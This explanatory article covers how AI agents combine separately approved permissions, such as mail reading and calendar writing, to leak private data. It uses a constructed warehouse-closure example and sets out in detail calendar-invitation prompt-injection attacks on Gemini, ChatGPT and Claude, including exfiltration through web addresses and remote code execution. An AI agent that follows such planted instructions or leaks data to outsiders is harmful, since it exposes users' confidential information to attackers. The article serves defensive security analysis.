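# How separately safe permissions combine to leak private data in AI agents

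## How agents receive and use permissions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail reader, a calendar or a file store. To act for someone, it needs permissions, which are standing grants that each allow one kind of operation on one service. Users and administrators normally judge permissions one at a time. Each may look harmless, but together they can allow more than anyone intended. For example, an agent that is allowed to read email and create calendar events can copy a private message into an invitation sent to an outsider.

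Microsoft describes the same pattern in company deployments. When an agent has access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, each integration can look low-risk on its own, but together they let the agent correlate data across all of them and take actions that no one authorised as a whole.

### Tool calls

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs to ask the user something.

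The model never touches a mailbox or a calendar itself. It produces text, and an application around it does the rest. The worked example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, is a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The application sends the model the question, along with a list of available tools. Here there is one, `get_weather`, which takes a location.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the argument "Paris".
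3. The application runs the matching code and gets a result, 25 degrees.
4. The application sends the model the tool definitions, the original question, the call and the result.
5. The model answers in words, or makes another call, and the cycle goes on for as long as the task requires.

The fourth step adds a tool's result to the text that the model reads next. After ten calls, that text contains the user's request and all ten results, unless the application has trimmed some of it. One continuous run is called a session, and anything the agent reads during a session can influence what it does later in that session. By default, the model also chooses which tools to call and how many.

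Data leaves through the arguments of a tool call. A tool for sending email might take a recipient and a body, and the model writes both. The application can require the body to be text, but it cannot determine from the call alone whether that text came from the user's request, a public web page or a medical letter that the agent opened four calls earlier.

### Connectors, skills and the Model Context Protocol

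A connector is software that links an agent to an outside service and exposes that service's operations as tools. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* uses the word "app" for a connector and gives Google Drive and Slack as examples. A skill is an installable package of instructions and code that adds to an agent's abilities, and it does not have to connect to an outside service. OpenAI also distributes plugins, which bundle apps, skills or both.

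Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and later donated to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools perform actions.

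MCP divides the work among three kinds of software. A server exposes the tools of one service, such as a mail account. The host is the application in which the agent runs, and it uses a separate client to connect to each server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another. This is a sensible protection against a malicious or careless server. But the host gathers context from all the servers, so the model's input contains data from both the mail server and the calendar server, even though the two are isolated from each other.

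This isolation makes it harder for a server to catch a leak. A calendar server that receives a request to create an event gets the title, guests and description, but not the source of the description. Since the July 2026 version, the protocol has had no sessions of its own, so each request stands alone and any continuity between calls comes from what the model carries forward.

MCP therefore leaves this kind of check to the host and its clients. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human be able to refuse any tool call, and that applications show users a call's inputs before making it, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration" (sending data to someone who should not have it). An application can follow the protocol without doing either.

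### Scopes and consent screens

Before a connector can access a user's account, the service that holds the account must authorize it. Most large services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give software limited access without sharing a password. OAuth divides access into scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail". The software requests scopes, the service shows them to the user on a consent screen, and the user accepts or declines.

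Google sorts Gmail scopes into three tiers. "See and edit your email labels" is non-sensitive. "Send email on your behalf" is sensitive, and an app that requests it may have to pass an additional review. "View your email messages and settings" is restricted, the strictest tier, because it gives wide access to user data. Google's list rates each scope individually and has no tier for combinations, either of Gmail scopes or of a Gmail scope with one from another service.

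A single scope, shown as one line on a consent screen, can let an agent both read private data and send it out. OpenAI lists `gmail.modify` as the Gmail scope that ChatGPT requests. Google describes that scope as covering reading, composing and sending email, everything short of immediate permanent deletion. The person who consents also can't always approve permissions separately. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* notes that when an administrator approves ChatGPT's access to a company's Outlook accounts, Microsoft's confirmation screen has no checkboxes for separate permissions, so the administrator must accept the whole selected request or cancel it.

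The agent's own application adds a second layer of control. For a connected app, OpenAI offers settings that may include "always ask", "allow read actions", "allow low-risk actions" and, for some apps, "allow all actions". These settings control when ChatGPT asks for approval, not what it can access. Anthropic lets users of Claude mark each action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked. In Anthropic's example, a user always lets Claude read the calendar but approves each invitation before it is sent. That would catch some leaks, provided the user reads the invitation. Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to the approval prompts in tasks with dozens of actions.

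All these controls are per-permission policies, which allow or deny each permission without regard to the others that the agent holds. However strict or carefully tuned, such a policy doesn't account for what two allowed operations do in sequence. Nobody could assess this at the consent screen anyway because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, the user consents before anyone knows which calls the agent will make.

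Agents also accumulate permissions that users granted at different times. The Apple news site 9to5Mac reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT can draw on several connected accounts when a task needs them, including personal and work accounts. A user may have approved access to a personal mailbox in spring and a work calendar in autumn, for unrelated reasons.

### Fixed paths and chosen paths

Judging permissions one at a time is less risky with ordinary software, because the code determines in advance which data goes where. For example, an invoicing program might have permission to read a customer database and to send email. Both permissions are broad, but the code uses them only to fill a template with a customer's name, address and amount due and email it to that same customer. An auditor can read the code and list every field that could appear in an email.

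An agent given the same two permissions follows no fixed path, so any field can reach any recipient, depending on what the agent decides during the session. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes a similar distinction between "workflows", in which language models and tools follow predefined code paths, and agents, which direct their own use of tools. If a manager types "let Dana know how the Hartley account is doing", that request links the database to Dana's inbox. No programmer created that link, and no auditor could have found it earlier, because it did not exist until the manager typed the request.

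The result is a compound action, a sequence of permitted operations whose joint effect goes beyond what any single permission was for. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who propose a way to control such sequences in *ChainCaps*, call it "permission laundering" when an agent passes every check on its separate tools and still produces an unsafe result. Their example is an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) treats such sequences as the threat itself, with no specific adversary behind them.

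Most of what people want from an agent is a compound action, and these actions can be harmless. For example, "read this and tell Dana" is a fine request when Dana is allowed to know the answer. Whether a compound action leaks data depends on the information flow, meaning the movement of data, or of anything derived from it, from where the agent read it to where it ends up. Derived data matters because the summary in the *ChainCaps* example might not share a single sentence with the confidential document, and a filter that looks for copied text would let it through.

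A flow becomes a leak when it reaches an outgoing channel, which is any operation whose effect someone other than the user can observe. Sending email qualifies, as do many less obvious operations. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, includes creating or editing documents, updating customer records, and generating images or videos. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds loading an image from the web and offering the user a link to click. In both cases, the web address can contain the stolen data, and whoever runs the server at that address receives it.

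### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Agents that read email, web pages or shared documents take in untrusted content, which is text written by someone other than the user. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in this content to get the agent to follow them as if they came from its user. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that searches an inbox and finds a message telling it to forward the last ten emails to a stranger, which a vulnerable model might do.

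The weakness comes from how the model receives its input. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", describes everything being glued together into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so the user's request and the stranger's email arrive in the same stream. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older attack on databases, in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably stop that attack because a database can keep commands and data apart. David C argues that a language model has no such boundary to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training and filters can make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but he doubts that they will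 ever eliminate it.

He also proposes thinking of it differently, as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase comes from Norm Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing records were lost.

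Both permissions had good reasons behind them. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler served "two masters", the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and could not specify whose authority it was using for which file. He also observed that the code for the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. To notice this in time, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

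An agent is more exposed than Hardy's compiler, because an attacker doesn't have to run it and only has to write to someone whose agent reads the mail. Surapani and colleagues trace a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was only to read. The payment service finds the credential valid and pays, since it has no information showing that the request began with a stranger's email.

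### Three routes to harm

An attacker is not always necessary, however. A combination of permissions can cause harm in three ways:

- An attacker steers the agent by planting instructions in something it reads.
- The agent picks the wrong destination for private data, with nobody interfering.
- The agent infers something private from pieces that look harmless separately.

Of the ways an agent can leak private data, inference least resembles theft. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that combines a calendar, location data, email and contacts, and works out a relationship between two people that none of these sources disclosed. They compare this to a known problem with statistical databases, where someone can deduce a protected fact from the answers to a series of permitted questions. But the usual database remedies, such as adding noise to the answers, do not carry over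 easily to an agent that reasons in ordinary language across several services. Even a perfect detector of planted instructions would not help, because this kind of leak can happen without any.

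## Reading email and writing calendar events, step by step

The people and messages in this example are constructed, but the tools, scopes and event fields come from Google's documentation for developers.

Ruth runs operations at a manufacturing company. She has connected an assistant to her work accounts and allowed it to read her email and create calendar events. Owen works for an outside haulage firm that moves goods from the company's warehouse in Leeds. Ruth types: "Set up half an hour with Owen on Thursday at ten about the haulage contract, and put some background in the invite."

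1. The agent searches her mailbox with a tool called `search_threads` and finds two conversations. In one, Owen asks whether the company wants to renew the contract, which runs until June. In the other, the finance director tells Ruth that the company will shut the Leeds warehouse at the end of March, and asks her to keep this to herself until the staff have heard.
2. The agent opens both conversations with `get_thread`, so their text joins Ruth's request in the model's input.
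3. The agent writes some background and calls `create_event`.
4. Google puts the event on Ruth's calendar and emails Owen an invitation.

The call in the third step looks like this:

```json
{
  "summary": "Haulage contract",
  "startTime": "2026-12-10T10:00:00",
  "endTime": "2026-12-10T10:30:00",
  "attendees": [{"email": "owen@haulier.example"}],
  "description": "The contract runs until June. Leeds closes in March, so we should discuss ending it early."
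}
```

Owen now knows about the closure before the people who work there do. Nobody attacked Ruth, and the agent chose background that was relevant to the meeting. An attacker could try to trigger the same kind of call through prompt injection, and researchers have used calendar invitations this way against Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude.

Ruth's setup is ordinary. Google offers official connectors for Gmail and Calendar that include the tools in the example. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes Claude searching and reading a user's email, creating events and managing their attendee lists in one conversation.

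### The two scopes

Google closely scrutinizes the email-reading half of Ruth's setup. The agent needs a scope from Google's restricted tier, such as `gmail.readonly`, to read the messages. Google also requires a security assessment if an app stores or transmits restricted data on servers.

To create the event, the agent needs either the `calendar` or the `calendar.events` permission. Google describes `calendar.events` as "View and edit events on all your calendars", without mentioning invitations or email. Nylas, which sells software for connecting applications to mail and calendar accounts, lists Microsoft's counterpart as `Calendars.ReadWrite`, a name that doesn't suggest sending either.

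The calendar scopes probably belong to the middle tier, "sensitive", though developers' accounts differ. Procesio's *Google OAuth Scopes*, a software vendor's guide, lists both as sensitive, while Nylas' *How to create Google calendar events* calls both restricted. In *Google Calendar API Scopes*, Shead (2021) described getting stuck in Google's review over a narrower calendar scope, also sensitive, after twice sending a video of how a client would add an appointment. Such a video can show what a booking form does but not everything an agent might write in an event.

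### What the guest receives

The agent's tool requires only a title, a start time and an end time. The title, description and location all accept free text, and the description can contain HTML. An event can also link to up to 25 files, according to Google's *Events* documentation. The guest list accepts email addresses from inside or outside Ruth's company.

Guests can read all of this. Marking the event as private would not have helped, because Google lets only attendees view a private event's details, and Owen is an attendee. By default, guests can also invite other people, so Owen could invite a colleague, who would then see the same description.

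Google's agent tool notifies all attendees by default, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*. The programming interface that developers already used doesn't notify guests by default, though the insert page in Google's *Events* documentation warns that some emails might still go out. The call above leaves out the notification setting, so Owen gets an email. If he used Google Calendar, the event would have reached him even with notifications off, since Google's *Create events* explains that a new event appears on every guest's primary calendar.

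The programming interface also has an optional `source` field, visible only to the event's creator, which can hold the subject line of the email that the event came from. The agent's version of the tool has no such field. Adding one would give Ruth a useful clue, but the model would fill it in, and the calendar could not verify that the model had listed every email it used.

### Why every check passes

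Ruth's event passes four ordinary security checks:

| Check | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Did Ruth agree to each scope? | Pass: she accepted both mail reading and event editing |
| Scope | Does the agent's credential cover each call? | Pass: `gmail.readonly` covers the reading and `calendar.events` covers the new event |
| Call format | Are the required fields present and valid? | Pass: the event has a title, times and a valid address |
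| Audit log | Does each call have a complete entry? | Pass: every entry shows a permitted action on Ruth's behalf |

All four work as designed. In its July 2026 guidance, Microsoft advises every service to re-check an agent's role and scope on each call instead of trusting the software that coordinates the agent. This protects well against forged or excessive requests. But Ruth's agent would pass Google Calendar's check every time, because it is allowed to create events.

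The audit log is more useful after a leak. Microsoft warns that logs often show which tool an agent called but not who authorised the action or whether it was within the intended scope. It recommends recording the agent's identity, its role, the resource, the user it acted for and an identifier that links related calls. With these details, an investigator could see that the agent opened the finance director's email shortly before it wrote to Owen. The investigator would still have to read both the email and the invitation to learn that the invitation revealed private information from the email, and Owen would already have received it.

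Ruth might get a chance to stop the event. *Configure the Calendar MCP server* describes approval requests that Google's servers send before sensitive actions, such as sending emails or modifying shared calendar events. Claude also asks before each action by default, but owners of Team and Enterprise plans can let members skip the question for certain actions. If the prompt showed the whole event description, Ruth would have a fair chance of catching the leak. She would need to read two sentences that she already knows are true and remember that Owen knows only one of them.

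Whether an application asks the user for confirmation may depend on the hints that come with each tool. Google's hints for `create_event` mark it as neither read-only nor destructive, which is reasonable for a tool that adds an event. They also mark it as not "open world", which Google defines as able to interact only with internal entities. That seems to conflict with the tool's ability to email outside guests. Google notes that most applications treat hints as untrusted, but says the hints can help them decide when to ask for confirmation. An application that asked only before destructive or open-world calls would have sent Owen's invitation without asking.

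Administrators can add data loss prevention, which scans content for sensitive information. It works well on data with a recognisable format, such as payment card numbers, but it can miss "Leeds closes in March" because that looks like any other sentence about a warehouse.

### An outgoing channel without the word "send"

Creating a calendar event with a guest sends information to that guest. Owen gets an email, but his copy of the event alone would be enough to reveal its contents. Software companies still tend to treat calendars as storage and email as communication.

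Google, for example, lists both "create draft emails" and "schedule meetings" among the things an agent can do with its connectors. A draft stays in Ruth's mailbox until someone sends it, but a meeting with a guest has no such delay unless an approval prompt adds one. Anthropic's assistant could create calendar events, and so send invitations containing a paragraph of text, before it could send email. Anthropic's *Google Calendar* page already offered `create_event` in April 2026, while sending Gmail messages was still new in August, when TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reported that users were divided about it.

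Nylas gives inconsistent guidance on creating events. In its instructions for creating them, it warns developers in bold, "You're about to send a real event invite!" On a separate page of security advice for agents, it asks for explicit confirmation before any operation that sends, deletes or modifies something, but doesn't name creating events. It provides a two-step confirmation for sending email and tells developers to track "especially sends and deletes". A developer who follows that advice literally could let an agent create events without confirmation.

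MITRE draws a better boundary. Its entry on exfiltration through agent tools covers any tool that can perform write operations, and describes how an action that looks legitimate can carry sensitive information in the tool's input parameters. The `description` in Ruth's event is such a parameter. The entry assumes that the recipient is an adversary, which Owen is not, but the mechanism is the same.

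Many other write operations can have outside readers:

- **Shared documents:** if a supplier can open a document, the supplier can read whatever an agent adds to it.
- **Tickets:** a comment on a support ticket may be visible to the customer who opened it.
- **Automatic replies:** an out-of-office event can include a message for people whose invitations the calendar declines. The event needs no guests for its text to reach them.
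- **Sharing settings:** a separate Google scope lets software change who has access to a calendar, which can expose every event on it at once.

Changes to a guest list are especially easy to miss. Suppose Ruth and the finance director already have an event called "Leeds closure", with the plan in its description. Later, Ruth asks the agent to add Owen to "the Leeds meeting", and it picks this event by mistake. The agent's call contains an event identifier and some email addresses but nothing confidential, so a filter that checked the call for sensitive content would not flag it. The confidential text is already in the event, and the update gives Owen access to it. The patch page in Google's *Events* documentation shows that an update can also trigger notifications to guests.

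### How far least privilege goes

Least privilege is the principle of giving software only the permissions its task requires. It is a strong protection here because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. An agent that has never had access to Ruth's email can't put her messages in an invitation, even if it makes a mistake or someone tries to trick it.

The principle is easy to apply to many agents. Nylas recommends that an agent that schedules meetings should be able to read the calendar and create events but have no access to email, and that one that summarises an inbox should have read-only access. Both agents could do their jobs without being able to leak the closure through a calendar event. Users can often make this choice themselves. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* uses almost the same pair of permissions in its example, where an app requests access to both email and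 calendar, and a user who wants it only for the calendar can grant calendar access and refuse email access.

Agents probably have a good deal of access they don't need. According to Google, agents in a company's Google Workspace can request access to all Google data by default, although administrators can limit them to particular scopes. In Microsoft's description of how access grows, a team gives an agent a broad reading role because that is quick, then adds permission to write when it wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, without reconsidering the original role. If Ruth uses her assistant only to find free slots, she should disconnect her mailbox, which would prevent this leak without taking away anything she uses.

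Her request to the agent did need both services, however. She wanted background from her email in an invitation to an outsider, so removing either permission would have meant doing part of the work herself. The next possibility is to keep both services and narrow what the agent can do with each:

| Narrower permission | Is there a Google scope for it? | Would it stop this leak? | What would Ruth lose? |
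|---|---|---|---|
| Email headers, without the message text | Yes, `gmail.metadata` | Yes, unless a subject line mentions the closure | Summaries and background from messages |
| Only the message she has open | Yes, for Gmail add-ons | Yes, unless she has the finance director's message open | Searching her mailbox |
| Only free and busy times | Yes, `calendar.events.freebusy` | Yes | Creating events |
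| Events only on calendars she owns | Yes, `calendar.events.owned` | No | Editing events on colleagues' calendars |
| Events without guests | No | Yes, unless outsiders can read the calendar | Inviting anyone |
| Guests from her company only | No | Yes | Meetings with suppliers, customers and job applicants |
| Guests, but no text written by the agent | No | Yes, for practical purposes | Agendas and background |

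The scope that limits an agent to calendars the user owns would not prevent this leak. Ruth owns her calendar and the event belongs on it, so the agent could still create the event. The leak depends on who can read the event, which the scope doesn't restrict. Google's agent tool also doesn't list this scope among those it accepts, although the ordinary programming interface does. Google lists 20 calendar scopes, covering such things as settings, subscriptions and public calendars, but none restricts who can be invited to an event.

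A scope limited to guests within the company would be a useful addition. It would block leaks to outsiders with little inconvenience for the many people who schedule mostly internal meetings, though Ruth would have to invite Owen by hand. The agent could still send the same description to a supervisor at the Leeds warehouse, who is a colleague but also the sort of person the finance director wanted to keep the secret from.

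A company could also let the agent create internal events freely but require approval whenever a guest is from outside. The agent could still set up meetings with suppliers, and Ruth would have fewer invitations to review. She would have seen the message to Owen before it was sent. But if her job is mostly meetings with suppliers, she would again have to approve most of what the agent does.

Microsoft suggests dividing the work differently, with separate roles or tools for reading and writing, and extra permissions that last only as long as a workflow needs them. These measures limit what an agent can do at any moment, but they don't remove what it has already read. Suppose the agent's access to Ruth's mailbox expires before it gains access to her calendar. It never holds both permissions, yet the finance director's message is still in the model's input when the agent writes the event. For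 the separation to work, the agent would have to start a new session before writing, with only a vetted part of what it had learned. A person or program would have to decide that the contract's end date may go into the new session and the closure may not.

Microsoft also suggests restricting access by the sensitivity of the data. If the finance director had marked the message as confidential and the agent could not open confidential messages, the leak would not have happened and Ruth would still have got her invitation. This is the best result of any restriction considered here, but it relies on people marking their messages correctly. The agent also could not use confidential messages for harmless purposes, such as preparing Ruth for a meeting with the finance director. Flow labels, which stay with the data after the agent has read it, are an attempt to avoid that limitation.

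Microsoft also recommends tools that analyse an agent's permissions in aggregate. Such a tool would correctly flag Ruth's assistant, but it would also flag every other assistant that reads email and schedules meetings with outsiders. It would flag Ruth's assistant even if the finance director hadn't written to her. With the same permissions, the assistant would then have written an invitation that mentioned only the contract's end date, which Owen already knew.

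## Calendar invitations used against Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude

Ruth's agent leaked a secret through a calendar event that it wrote, but strangers can also put text in a calendar. Anyone who knows a person's email address can send an invitation, and Google Calendar may add it to that person's calendar before they respond, depending on their settings. The invitation's title and description are untrusted content that an agent may later read. Between August 2025 and February 2026, four research teams used calendar events to make an assistant combine permissions in ways that its user had not intended.

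### Gemini, August 2025: from the calendar to the windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistant on the web, in its mobile app and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. At the time, the assistant consisted of several specialised agents and an orchestrator. The orchestrator was a language model that handled the conversation with the user, planned the work and passed each task to the agent with the right tools. The calendar agent could read, create and delete events, and the home agent could operate lights, a boiler and internet-connected windows. On Android phones, a utilities agent could also open apps and web addresses.

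Google had tried to keep these abilities apart. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent kept its working context to itself and returned only its output. The attack travelled through that output:

1. The attacker sends the user an invitation with instructions in its title. The title begins with text that imitates the end of a list of events, so that the rest seems to come from outside the calendar.
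2. The user asks Gemini about the week's events. The calendar agent returns them to the orchestrator, including the malicious title.
3. The planted instructions tell Gemini to do nothing until the user types a common word, such as "thanks".
4. The user thanks Gemini, and the orchestrator has the home agent open a window.

The attack opened the window without breaking either of Google's rules. The calendar agent never started another agent, and the orchestrator was allowed to start the home agent. Nassi and colleagues call this technique "automatic agent invocation". It lets an attacker use tools that the agent reading the invitation never had. MCP's isolation of servers has the same gap.

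The researchers stole calendar data by sending two invitations. One contained an instruction for Gemini to write out a web address ending in the names of the day's meetings, and the other contained an instruction to open that address once the user said thanks. The phone's browser then requested the page, and the server logged the titles of six meetings. In a similar attack, a malicious email made Gemini leak the subject line of another email. The permissions involved were reading private data and opening a web page.

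The paper sets out 14 scenarios and rates each one with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars:

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user over Zoom; opening windows; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing for passwords or card numbers |
| High | Abusive messages; switching on the boiler; switching lights on or off; locating the user |
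| Medium | Spam; deleting calendar events; downloading a file to the user's phone |
| Low | Disinformation |

Each rating combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy harms. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time, and for how much the user has to do. Most scenarios average 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". An attacker needs a laptop, the victim's email address, a computing graduate's skills and less than a day.

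The abstract puts 73% of the risks at high or above, but the paper lists ten out of 14, or 71%. The narrow margin in the likelihood score doesn't affect that share, because all ten would still rate at least high if "very likely" became "likely". But likelihood measures how easy an attack is to attempt, not how often Gemini follows the planted instructions. The worm, which would collect the victim's contacts and send each of them the same malicious email, is also an extrapolation from the email theft.

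The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 and agreed to give it 90 days to prepare defences. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its reply, although the researchers had filmed the attacks against its live products. It still treated them as urgent. Google extended user confirmation to more of the assistant's sensitive operations, improved its detection of suspicious web addresses and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It then reran the original attacks and many variations to check that the defences worked.

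### ChatGPT, September 2025: from an invitation to the inbox

Eito Miyamura, founder of the security company EdisonWatch, demonstrated a shorter route to private email on 12 September 2025, days after OpenAI had added full support for MCP tools to ChatGPT. In the demonstration, ChatGPT could read a calendar, search an inbox and send email. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT's Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails*, the attacker sends an invitation containing instructions, and the victim doesn't have to accept it. When the victim asks ChatGPT to check the calendar and help prepare for the day, ChatGPT reads the invitation, searches the inbox for sensitive information and emails it to an address the attacker chose.

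Someone might well grant these permissions to an assistant that helps plan the day, and the request was ordinary too. Only the text in the invitation connected the calendar to the inbox, and the inbox to the attacker.

In his post, which Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* (2025) reproduces, Miyamura wrote that an attacker needed only the victim's email address. That was true of what the attacker had to know, but the victim's account also had to meet several conditions:

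- The user had to have connected both Gmail and Google Calendar to ChatGPT.
- The MCP feature that Miyamura used worked only in developer mode. OpenAI describes this mode as a beta feature, and in company workspaces only owners and administrators can use it to add custom connectors.
- The user had to give approval by hand.

Accounts differ on what users had to approve. SecurityWeek reported that they had to approve the chatbot's actions, while Miyamura, quoted by VPNHub, said that OpenAI "requires manual human approvals for every session". Approving each action would give users a chance to notice an email going to a stranger, but they might approve a whole session before ChatGPT had read the invitation, when there was nothing suspicious to notice.

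Miyamura expected users to approve anyway. "Decision fatigue is a real thing," he said, and people would "click approve, approve, approve". This is plausible, but a demonstration by someone who knows about the attack can't show how often unsuspecting users would approve.

Some of the conditions were already loosening. Tom's Hardware reported that in mid-August OpenAI had introduced its own Gmail and Google Calendar connectors, separate from the custom ones in developer mode. Once a user enabled them, ChatGPT could use them automatically unless the user turned that setting off. A question such as "What's on my calendar today?" could therefore bring an attacker's text into the session without the user choosing a source.

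EdisonWatch did not report the attack to OpenAI because it belongs to a known class of weaknesses and is not specific to ChatGPT, so there was no dedicated fix to assess. Tom's Hardware recommended changing Google Calendar's settings so that only invitations from known senders, or ones the user has accepted, appear on the calendar. This is a good precaution against strangers, but it does less against a colleague, a former friend or anyone else who has corresponded with the victim, and Nassi and colleagues list such people among the likely attackers. They also note that users might avoid the known-senders setting because Google warns that it may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts.

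### Gemini, January 2026: a calendar that leaks into itself

An attack by Miggo, an application security company, used two permissions on the same service, reading calendar events and creating them, and needed neither email nor a web browser. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) describes the steps. The researchers sent the target an invitation with instructions in its description. When the target later asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether they were free on Saturday, Gemini loaded the relevant events, including the malicious one. It then summarised the target's meetings for a particular day, private ones included, and wrote the summary into the description of a new event. The target saw only a reply that the time slot was free.

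Miggo reported that the attacker could see the new event "in many enterprise calendar configurations". Many companies let people see one another's calendars, so an event that is harmless where calendars are private can leak data where they are shared, even if the agent's permissions are the same. To know whether creating an event would disclose anything, a reviewer would have to check the calendar's sharing settings as well as the agent's scopes, and the sharing settings could change after the review.

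Checking for risky pairs of services, such as email and a calendar, would have missed this attack because it needed only the calendar. Google's privacy controls still applied to the original meetings, but the summary was new text in a new event and did not inherit their restrictions.

Miggo's instructions were also harder to recognise than those in the 2025 attacks on Gemini, in which Nassi and colleagues used titles filled with fake formatting and commands to take on a role. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Miggo's text was plausible as a request from the user. People do ask assistants to summarise a day's meetings and save the result in an event. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, contrasted this with traditional attacks on software, which often contain strings that a filter can block. Miggo's wording was harmless in itself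 and became an attack only because it came from an invitation instead of the user.

Google confirmed the vulnerability and mitigated it. Miggo's findings appeared on 19 January 2026, almost seven months after Google described its wider use of confirmations. Miggo, quoted by The Hacker News, said the attacker could read the data without the target "ever taking any action". This suggests Gemini created the event without asking for approval, perhaps because adding to the user's own calendar did not count as sensitive.

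### Claude, February 2026: an extension that was dangerous alone

On 9 February 2026, LayerX, a browser security company, published an attack that also began with a calendar event but ended with Claude running an attacker's code. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* is about add-ons for Anthropic's desktop application, each an MCP server that the user installs on their own computer with one click. These extensions run without the sandbox that normally limits what a browser extension can reach. LayerX reports that they can read any file, run system commands, use stored credentials and change the operating system's settings.

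The researchers gave Claude access to Google Calendar and to an extension that could run commands (LayerX gives Desktop Commander as an example). They created an event called "Task Management" with plain instructions to download code from a public repository and run it. Then they asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". Claude followed the instructions, which gave the code's author control of the computer.

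LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. It rates the severity 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale. The score is LayerX's own, assigned by its principal security researcher, Roy Paz, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. LayerX calls the attack "zero-click", although the user has to ask Claude to deal with the calendar.

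This case differs from the three others because one of the permissions was plainly dangerous on its own. An administrator who looked only at the command-running extension would have had good reason to refuse it, and refusing it would have prevented the attack. A company that let Gemini read and create calendar events had no comparable reason to refuse either permission.

Only the extension gave Claude the ability to do damage, but the calendar connector increased the risk. Claude might already have run a bad command because the user asked for one or because Claude made a mistake. The connector also let anyone who could get an event onto the user's calendar propose commands.

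LayerX reported the problem to Anthropic, which declined to fix it because it "falls outside our current threat model". Anthropic described the desktop software as a local development tool whose users choose which servers to run and what those servers may do. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if someone has intentionally installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts", and recommended the same caution as with any third-party software.

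The two companies disagree mainly about what the user consented to. LayerX argues that calendar data should never reach a program with such powers unless the user has explicitly agreed at least once. Anthropic implies that the user agreed by installing the extension and turning off the prompts. But a user can reasonably let Claude run commands without meaning to include those written by anyone who sends an invitation. Anthropic has a fair point that this user took an unusual risk, though its position would be much harder to defend in a case like Miggo's, where neither permission would have seemed risky to the user.

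The user's vague request also makes the problem harder. Claude was acting on the calendar as the user had asked, and if the user had written the event as a reminder, they might have wanted Claude to run the code. A model can't solve this just by ignoring every instruction it finds in a calendar, because "take care of it" means following some of them.

### How much better models help

One objection to these demonstrations is that they exploit weaknesses in particular models, and that newer models resist planted instructions much better. The evidence supports much of this, although models improved slowly at first.

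*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind that closely resemble the calendar attacks. In one, the attacker shares a calendar event with the user, who asks Gemini to summarise it. The event contains instructions to copy the user's passport number, which appeared earlier in the conversation, into the event's description, where the attacker can read it. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini made the correct tool call with the correct number.

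The researchers generated their attacks automatically. The most effective method had one model write many versions of the planted text, keep those that brought Gemini closest to the tool call the attacker wanted, and refine them. The researchers then tested the finished text in conversations they had not used to tune it. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, this method succeeded nearly every time in almost all settings. Developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

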